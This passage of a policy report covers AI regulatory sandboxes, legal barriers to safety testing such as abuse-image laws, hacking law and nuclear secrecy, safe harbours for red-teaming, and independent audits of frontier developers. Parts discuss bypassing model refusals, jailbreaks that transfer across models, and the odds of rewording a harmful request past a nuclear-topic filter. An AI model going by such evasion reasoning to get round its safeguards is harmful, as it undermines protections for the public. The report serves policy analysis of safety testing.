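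National sandboxes also create a risk that developers will choose the most lenient country. The European Commission drafted common rules for all AI sandboxes in December 2025, and they were still a draft when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). On 4 December 2026, member states also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for these principles as non-binding, but also as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

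### Real-world tests outside an EU sandbox

Developers can also test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a product goes on sale, but according to AGORA's text of the Act, the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets the terms for those tests.

The developer submits a testing plan to the national authority that supervises products on the market. According to RGPD's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This deadline is even shorter than the SANDBOX Act's, but the safeguards are much stricter. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard any of the system's decisions. The developer must report serious incidents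 and suspend the test if it cannot reduce the danger immediately. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the developer is liable for any damage.

People must also give informed consent before they take part. *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (Springlex, 2024) requires the developer to tell them the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience and how to have a decision reversed. They receive a dated copy of their consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data.

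The exception is law enforcement, which can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must not harm the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards. Avoiding harm may be hard to guarantee when a system flags someone as a suspect.

The July amendment let developers test more products this way. Article 60 originally covered a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. It now also covers products under certain EU safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, member states can permit tests of another group of regulated products if they first adopt a framework with most of the same safeguards.

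Each test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. The limit protects the public but also restricts how much evidence a test can collect. A clinic with two urgent requests each working day would see about 260 in six months. If its triage aid missed none, the clinic could rule out a miss rate above about 1.2%. That figure would fall to 0.6% with a full year of testing and to 0.3% with the two years allowed under the SANDBOX Act. Several clinics testing the aid together could collect the same evidence sooner.

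### Britain's two Growth Labs

DSIT's proposed AI Growth Lab would go further than the EU's sandboxes by granting time-limited exemptions from the law. Ministers would create a sandbox for a specific use, such as robots in factories. Each participant would need a licence setting out its safeguards and monitoring, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time. If a pilot succeeded, ministers could make the rule change permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a full Act.

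DSIT has not decided who would run the sandboxes. The two options are a single government-run lab that works with the regulators, or a lead regulator for each sandbox. DSIT expects a central lab to be better for products used in many sectors, and regulators to be better in heavily regulated fields. A regulator would also be more likely to know why a rule exists, but it might be too attached to its own rules to test them fairly.

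The proposal includes "red lines", laws that the Lab could never relax. DSIT intends these to cover safety provisions, consumer protection, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. But the radiation regulations in DSIT's X-ray example exist to protect patients. Either the Lab could not relax those regulations or the red lines do not cover every safety provision, and Parliament would have to decide which.

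DSIT collected evidence on the proposal from October 2025 to January 2026. A minister then told the House of Lords that the responses would inform forthcoming legislation, Westminster Brief reported. Chancellor Rachel Reeves promised a law on sandbox powers for autumn 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*.

Meanwhile, the government has launched an advisory version, starting with legal services. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, says this lab requires no changes to existing law. Applications were open from 3 August to 27 September 2026. Participants receive no funding, and Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) warns that taking part gives them neither regulatory approval nor a "safe harbour". The lab may help a start-up that doesn't know which rules apply to it, but it cannot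 help a company whose product is illegal, and helping such companies was DSIT's original reason for proposing a sandbox.

| Scheme | What it changes | Who decides | Longest trial | Protection for people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Suspends agency rules | The agency, with appeal to OSTP | Ten years with renewals | Public notice, right to sue |
| EU sandbox | No fines under the AI Act if the developer follows the plan and guidance | National authority | Set in the plan | Safeguards in the plan, liability for damage |
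| EU real-world test | Allows tests before sale | National authority | One year with extension | Consent, reversible decisions, liability |
| UK Growth Lab (proposal) | Suspends specified rules | Central lab or lead regulator | Not settled | Red lines, existing rights to redress |
| UK advisory lab | Nothing | Existing regulators | No exemption to expire | Existing law |

### What earlier sandboxes measured

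DSIT expects companies in the Growth Lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without a sandbox. It also says that sandboxes can bring products to market 40% faster. The second figure comes from DSIT's comparison of the FCA's Innovate project with the regulator's standard authorisations. Innovate includes the financial sandbox but also other help for companies, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference.

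Companies that enter a sandbox are not a random sample. Suppose 100 companies apply, and 20 promising ones will raise £10 million each while the other 80 will raise £1 million each. If the regulator admits the promising 20, participants will raise ten times as much per company as the rest, even if the sandbox does nothing for them. A fairer test would compare companies admitted this year with similar ones due to enter next year, before the second group starts. Any difference would then be more likely to come from the sandbox.

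The 40% figure is also limited as evidence about safety because it doesn't show why companies reached the market sooner. The regulator might have explained the rules clearly, so that companies made fewer mistakes in their applications, which would be a real improvement. It might also have checked less, which could leave customers worse off.

Other evidence also mostly concerns business. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. DSIT says participants in a Singaporean scheme reported significant increases in later investment. None of these results shows whether customers lost money or suffered other harm more often than customers of similar companies outside the sandbox. Investors might pay more for a company because a sandbox has freed it from the cost of protecting its customers.

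The AI Airlock, a sandbox run by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, seems more likely to produce safety evidence. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). One participant, TORTUS, makes software that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. DSIT says the Airlock would examine how often developers can update such products without putting patients at risk. In November 2026 the MHRA announced another sandbox, on how to evaluate the safety measures in AI products for mental health, according to its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

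### Evidence for everyone, risk for a few

Supporters of sandboxes rightly argue that a rule requiring a human to interpret every scan also prevents anyone from finding out what happens when no human does. Laboratory tests can measure the AI system's accuracy on old scans, but they can't show whether patients would get treatment sooner or whether other staff would catch its mistakes. Without a trial, the government must either keep the rule or repeal it based on guesses. Keeping it may mean that patients wait longer for a diagnosis.

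The objection is that the people who take the risk may not have agreed to it and may gain nothing from it. Patients can refuse to have an AI system read their scans if the hospital asks, but pedestrians can avoid delivery robots, another of DSIT's examples, only by staying off the pavement. The right to sue helps only after an injury, and it is worth little if the company is a start-up with no money. The SANDBOX Act does not require participants to carry insurance, although an agency could require it in an agreement.

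Much of this disagreement is about how much of the evidence requires a waiver. The hospital could first do a silent run, as the clinic did with its triage aid. That would reveal most of the system's mistakes without exposing patients to them. The case for a waiver is strong only once such a trial has gone well and the remaining questions are about what happens without the human. The regulator should refuse a waiver if the developer asks for one before doing a silent run.

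### When a waiver can show that a rule is unnecessary

To learn anything about safety, the regulator must know what harm the rule prevents and how often that harm occurs while the rule is in force. It also needs a comparison group. For example, a hospital could randomly assign scans to an AI system or to radiologists, with patients' consent, and have independent experts review both sets later.

The trial must also be large enough. If radiologists miss 3% of serious abnormalities and the AI system misses 4%, the hospital would need about 5,300 scans with serious abnormalities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that reports no incidents among its first few hundred patients has shown very little, particularly if nobody has looked for abnormalities the system missed.

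Someone independent of the company should also track harms, and may need to follow patients up after the waiver has expired. Patients whose cancer an AI system overlooked may not find out for years, so they will not appear in a 72-hour incident report. The regulator should also publish the results of trials that failed or that the company abandoned, because a list of only successes would make almost any rule look unnecessary.

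Even a well-run trial does not show that a rule is unnecessary, because the regulator selected the participating companies and they know it is watching them. Repealing the rule would free every company from it, including careless ones, and end the close supervision. A government could reduce this problem by first extending the waiver to ordinary companies under ordinary inspection, and repealing the rule only if the results are still good.

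## Laws that hinder safety testing itself

A regulatory sandbox lifts a rule so that a company can try out a product, but other laws forbid or discourage the earlier tests that would show whether the product is dangerous. Legislators wrote most of these laws long before generative AI, to stop people from making abuse images, breaking into computers, spreading nuclear secrets or fixing prices. They made little allowance for testers who come close to doing these things to find a fault.

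### Abuse imagery and the British testing defence

In Britain it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, including images generated by AI. To find out whether a model will produce such material, a tester has to ask for it, and if the model complies, the tester has made an illegal image.

Most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead, according to UK AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. For example, a tester might check whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it draws children in ordinary scenes, then infer that it could combine the two. This doesn't show whether the model's filters would stop the combination.

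The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". The Protection of Children Act 1978 already has a defence for someone who needed to make an image to prevent or investigate crime. A developer could have argued that its tests prevented crime, but it would have had to prove this as the defendant in a child abuse case. Few companies would ask their staff to take that risk, so the effect was probably much the same as a ban.

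The government announced a remedy in November 2025, and the bill containing it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they check whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or investigate whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The defence can also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and written guides to abusing children, so it matters for language models as well as image generators.

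Ministers can authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and works to remove abuse images online, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). They can also authorise civil servants. UK AISI expects the list of authorised testers to be short. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then choose the testers without a vote. They will choose testers for the whole United Kingdom. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records the British government's reason, which is that separate Scottish powers could lead to different criteria and leave testers unsure of the law.

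The Act leaves the conditions for testing to the regulations and ministers. They can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees, and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. The government promised to bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks and ways to support the researchers' wellbeing.

Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence. By December there was no public sign that they had made the regulations, so direct testing was probably as risky as before. A minister's June statement in UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026) that the government had "legislated to enable authorised safety testers" was accurate, but could be misread as saying that the defence already existed.

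The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence had not come into force by late August. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, explains that the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such models to find out what the models can do. Ministers should bring the defence into force before the offence, or at the same time. Otherwise a charity that obtained one of these models to study it would have to rely on proving in court that it was preventing crime.

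Authorised testing will produce abuse images. If a model gives an illegal image in response to 1% of a tester's requests, 3,000 requests will produce about 30. UK AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn list reliable detection of abuse material in model outputs as an unsolved technical problem, so people will probably have to look at some of the results. The images could leak, and some may resemble real children. The Home Office also acknowledged the risk of an authorised tester "failing substantially to comply" with safety conditions. Authorising only a few testers limits these dangers, but it leaves few people able to check a developer's claims, especially if most of the authorised testers are developers.

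The tests will also miss much of the problem because offenders adapt open-weight models on their own computers. UK AISI accepts that checks on the original models cannot fully prevent this. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Those figures don't show how many of the images came from adapted models, so it is hard to predict how much the number of reports would fall with better testing.

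### The same test under American law

American federal law also bans making and possessing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of real children, and has no exception for safety tests. It provides a narrow defence against possession charges, but not production charges, for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. A tester whose model produces such an image in response to 1% of requests would expect to have three, too many for the defence, after about 300 requests.

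In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on wholly virtual sexual images of children, so some of what a model produces may be lawful. But that protection doesn't cover obscene images and is much less likely to cover images of an identifiable child. A tester cannot know beforehand which kind the model will produce. There seems to be no public record of American prosecutors charging a developer over a good-faith safety test. However, several of the offences carry long mandatory prison sentences, so a company's lawyers have good reason not to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

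Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should protect developers who test their models for child sexual abuse material. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have NIST write voluntary practices for finding such material in training data, and would give developers who follow them limited protection from liability. The bill would reduce the legal risk of cleaning a dataset, but not the risk of testing whether a finished model will produce illegal images.

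Researchers can check training data with less legal risk than they can test a model directly. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of billions of images used to train image generators. It compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, and outside bodies with legal permission to check the matches confirmed more than 1,000. This method relies on the images already being known, so it cannot replace a direct test of a model, whose output is new.

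### Hacking law, copyright and terms of service

Outside researchers face different obstacles, even when the material they ask a model for is legal. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI's agreements waive these terms, but a university researcher with an ordinary account has no such protection.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is the most serious threat as written, but the risk in practice is smaller. The Act forbids access to a computer "without authorization", which a researcher might take to include access that breaks a site's terms of service. In 2020, in a case about researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, a federal court held that breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the Act. The Justice Department has also told its prosecutors since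 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a study of racial bias, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. The risk also rises if the company has told the researcher to stop. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a firm that had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook withdrew its permission.

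Losing an account is a more practical problem. The artist Reid Southen lost access to Midjourney, an image generator, after showing that it could produce near-copies of film scenes. Midjourney did not need a court order to suspend him. Suspension can end a study halfway through, and researchers who expect it may choose less aggressive tests.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer also protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. It could let universities or another trusted body vet the researchers, or let suspended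 researchers appeal. The technical safe harbour matters more in practice, because researchers who lose access to a model can't test it, even if the developer has promised not to sue them.

More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some work on model safety. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group drew up a standard form for reporting flaws and proposed a centre to pass reports to every affected developer, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published model wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. These protections all depend on the developer, which can define good faith narrowly or withdraw its promise.

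A safe harbour could also protect people with bad motives. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon, or a competitor copying a model's answers on a large scale, could claim to be doing research. The proposal reduces this risk by protecting only those who follow the reporting rules and letting developers act against real abuse. Vetting would reduce it further, but it could exclude independent researchers like Southen, who found a flaw without belonging to an approved institution.

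Copyright law turned out to be a smaller obstacle than researchers had feared. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting this kind of research.

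The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important, but found that the petitioners' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, such as their power to suspend accounts, rather than from Section 1201. The office also doubted that common methods, such as writing prompts that bypass a model's refusals, amounted to breaking a technical lock. Its reasoning gave researchers some reassurance, though a court could still disagree. The exemptions from that round last until October 2027, so the next round is the first regular chance to change the result. A new exemption would probably help only the few researchers who have to break a real lock, and it would not require any company to restore an account.

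### Nuclear secrets

Secrecy law does hinder safety testing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret unless the government has declassified it, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document. As in CAISI's classified tests, only people with a clearance can properly judge a model's answers. They may not be allowed to explain their judgment to the developer, because confirming that a detail is correct could reveal a secret.

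Anthropic has dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment in 2024. It later gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones on topics such as nuclear power or medicine. NNSA could write this list without including the secrets, and Anthropic used it to build a filter.

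Testing the filter raised a second confidentiality problem because Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations. The company generated more than 300 artificial prompts instead. It reported in August 2025 that the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the rest. These results are good, but the test was small. If about 80 of the prompts were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean many innocent conversations flagged on a popular service. With a 5.2% miss rate, someone who rewords a harmful request 20 times also has about a two-in-three chance of getting past the filter at least once, if each attempt is independent. The failed attempts would raise alarms, however, and Anthropic could suspend the account.

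An exemption from the Atomic Energy Act would make this work easier to check, but it could put weapon designs on company servers, where a single successful breach could expose them. It is safer to give more testers security clearances and to share warning signs instead of secrets, as NNSA did. Outsiders then have to trust both parties, because they cannot see what the cleared staff asked Claude or judge whether the list of warning signs left something out.

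### Competition law and shared results

If a developer discovers that a new training method gives models a dangerous ability, its competitors would benefit from knowing. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and lawyers are wary when competitors exchange plans. Sharing a test result can reveal how capable an unreleased model is and when it will be ready.

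Fear of competition law limits the sharing of safety information more than the law itself does. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found. The two federal competition authorities had said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break competition law. A 2015 statute exempted the sharing of certain information on cyber threats, but it may not cover findings about biology. Congress let the statute lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025.

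In December 2024 the antitrust authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made it less clear what the law allows. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Requesting a letter seems a better first step than creating a new exemption, because it would show whether anything useful is forbidden. Developers can also give their results separately to CAISI, which could warn other developers without revealing a release date.

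The legal risk is greater when companies agree on what to do with the results. If five developers agreed to hold back any model that scored above a certain level on a hacking test, they might prevent serious harm, but they would also reduce competition. A broad exemption could protect agreements whose real purpose was to delay a cheaper rival or to impose tests that only large companies can afford. Any exemption should therefore cover sharing safety findings but not prices or launch plans, and a government body should have to approve joint delays.

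### A barrier to testing and a duty to test

Politicians can use the phrase "removing barriers" for two nearly opposite changes, relaxing safety requirements on developers and making new safety tests legal. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, three days later, signed an order entitled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Developers no longer had to report their test results, but no new safety test became legal. The British defence would make a new test possible without requiring anyone to carry it out.

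IWF welcomed the defence but also wants mandatory assessment before release. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* notes that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". The children's charity NSPCC also said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. In a poll reported in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 78% of British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products. This shows broad sympathy for mandatory testing, though the question did not mention costs or delays. A voluntary scheme, like NIST's AITE program, may attract mainly the developers that expect to do well.

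The government has not agreed to make testing for abuse material mandatory. When an MP asked about it in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a broader law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model and evaluate it, and the leading American developers still sell their models in Europe. Developers could delay a British launch to avoid an expensive review, but a duty only to check image generators for child abuse material would cost much less than a general review of every advanced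 model.

Britain would still have to finish the legal defence for testing first, because Parliament cannot sensibly require companies to run a test for which their staff could be imprisoned.

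## Independent assessment and the cost of delay

Six technology companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety controls, although American federal law does not require developers to have outsiders test their most advanced models. The companies' leaders and President Trump signed the promise, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment's effect on safety depends on who does the checking and whether the companies act on the findings. A thorough check can also delay a useful product.

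### What the companies promised

The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models, in training and in use, for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The second is an internal team that makes sure these controls work and any problems get fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the response.

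The clause on outside assessment covers the company's controls but does not mention testing the model itself. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a company runs its hacking test on every new model even if the test is too easy to reveal much.

According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own assessors and keep the findings private, and the agreement's text mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its promise. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The commission might still sue a company that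 falsely advertised an independent audit, but probably not one that quietly skipped the audit.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came as calls grew for tighter guardrails on AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

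Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. At the time, staff from METR, a non-profit evaluation group, had been working inside Anthropic for about seven weeks.

Little has visibly happened since. Trump said at the time that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would sit on it. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nobody has publicly given it a role in the audits. In November OpenAI announced a first phase of "embedded assessments" by outside organisations, which may turn out to be how it keeps the promise. By early December no signatory seemed to have published an audit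 under the commitment.

### What makes an assessor independent

The commitment does not define "independent". Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but anyone can check her objection against the commitment's text. To judge whether an assessor is independent, a reader needs to know who pays it, who chose it, what it can see, whether it may publish and whether anyone has to act on its findings.

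An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to lose the client, and the reward can also come later, as a job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can answer no. By comparison, contributors to the scientific journal *PNAS* are asked to declare competing interests from the previous four years. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard allows donors to an evaluator to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

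A competitor's money could bias an assessor in the opposite direction. Anthropic invested in April 2025 in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models and is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the assessment. There is no evidence that Anthropic influences Goodfire's work, but the connection gives OpenAI an easy way to dismiss an unwelcome finding, which is a good reason to avoid such ties even when everyone is honest.

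A developer that chooses its assessor can pick a lenient one, or give a strict one a narrow assignment. Desai gives the example of a firm reviewing controls it helped design. An unpaid assessor can also feel pressure if it needs the developer's permission to return the next year. Disclosure rules do little to relieve this pressure, because every assessor that relies on voluntary access faces it.

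### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with deep access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. It interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. By comparison, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

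METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

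When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

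Access to Anthropic's private risk report made a clear difference to one finding. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, the public would have learned more from "about two" than from "not yet two", and nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference without the private report.

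METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster, a plausible concern in a study of how to speed up AI research. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not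 discuss.

The redactions matter more here than they would for a simple measurement because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's interpretation without revealing the redacted material to Anthropic's rivals.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyse data. Bak-Coleman identified a stronger reason to question METR's independence, which is that one of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He cites the assessment's own disclosures, so METR does not seem to have hidden this. One person's job prospects do not invalidate the team's work, particularly when the team criticised Anthropic, but METR could have avoided the doubt by taking that person off the project.

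Anthropic had no obligation to act on the findings. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's work may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic's stated reason makes this uncertain.

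### Auditors and federal research centres

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes making deep access routine. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with accepted standards. The paper defines four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems at the first to continuous checks of the company at the fourth, using methods meant to work even if it tried to deceive the auditors. METR's access was deep but ended after eleven weeks, so it was far from the fourth level.

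The levels would help with the problem Desai describes of customers mistaking a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details have to stay confidential, so the public would still have to rely on the auditor's opinion, much as shareholders rely on a financial auditor's. Companies pay their own financial auditors too. After the collapse in 2001 of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, Congress restricted such consulting and created a board to inspect auditors, but AI auditing has no equivalent body.

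A market for independent assessment is developing. Desai reports that the professional body for American accountants and a company called AIUC now jointly offer an examination of a firm's data controls and technical tests of its AI agents. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could shut out small developers.

The government could pay outside assessors instead. The Federation of American Scientists wants them involved in the classified review under Executive Order 14409, and federally funded research and development centres are candidates. Universities, companies or non-profits run these centres, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for a federal sponsor. Many of the centres' staff have security clearances, and federal procurement rules require the centres to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. They could check the NSA's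 test and its scoring without depending on a developer for income.

Such a centre would still depend on its sponsor for funding. If NSA were the sponsor, the centre would have a reason not to contradict it, so another agency should hold the contract. The work would be secret, and developers could still decline to take part.

Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group's commentary on a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations, compares government-run assessment with a new industry of private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run system might be faster and more independent. That seems right for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where the government has the experts and classified information. The argument is less persuasive for reviews of a developer's internal management, which professional auditors have more experience examining.

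| | Joint Commitment | METR at Anthropic | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Federal research centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Not specified | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | Probably the developer, as in financial auditing | The government |
| Who chooses the assessor | Apparently the developer | Anthropic had to agree | Probably the developer | The government |
| Access | Not specified | Internal data, interviews, private risk report | Deep access to confidential information | Secret tests, plus whatever the developer agrees to share |
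| Publication | Not required | Yes, after redactions | Conclusions, with confidential evidence withheld | Probably only with the government's permission |
| Duty to act | Board committee oversees the response, with no stated penalty | None | None without a law or contract | None under the order |

### What 20 more days are worth

Deep assessments take time, so someone has to decide when to stop. The following numbers are invented to show how that decision works.

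Suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the flaw would cost the public $10 billion. The expected loss is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. The assessors have done enough work to have a 40% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and another 20 days would raise that chance to 60%. If the developer fixes whatever they find, the extra time prevents another 20% of the expected loss:

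2% × $10 billion × (60% − 40%) = $40 million, or $2 million a day

The extra testing is worthwhile if each day of delay costs less than $2 million. That cost should include everything people lose by waiting, such as the work the model would have saved them. It should mostly leave out sales lost to a rival, because the customer still gets a model.

Assessors tend to find the easiest faults first. If another 20 days of testing raised the chance of detection only from 60% to 70%, each day would be worth $1 million. Even a cautious government should therefore stop testing at some point.

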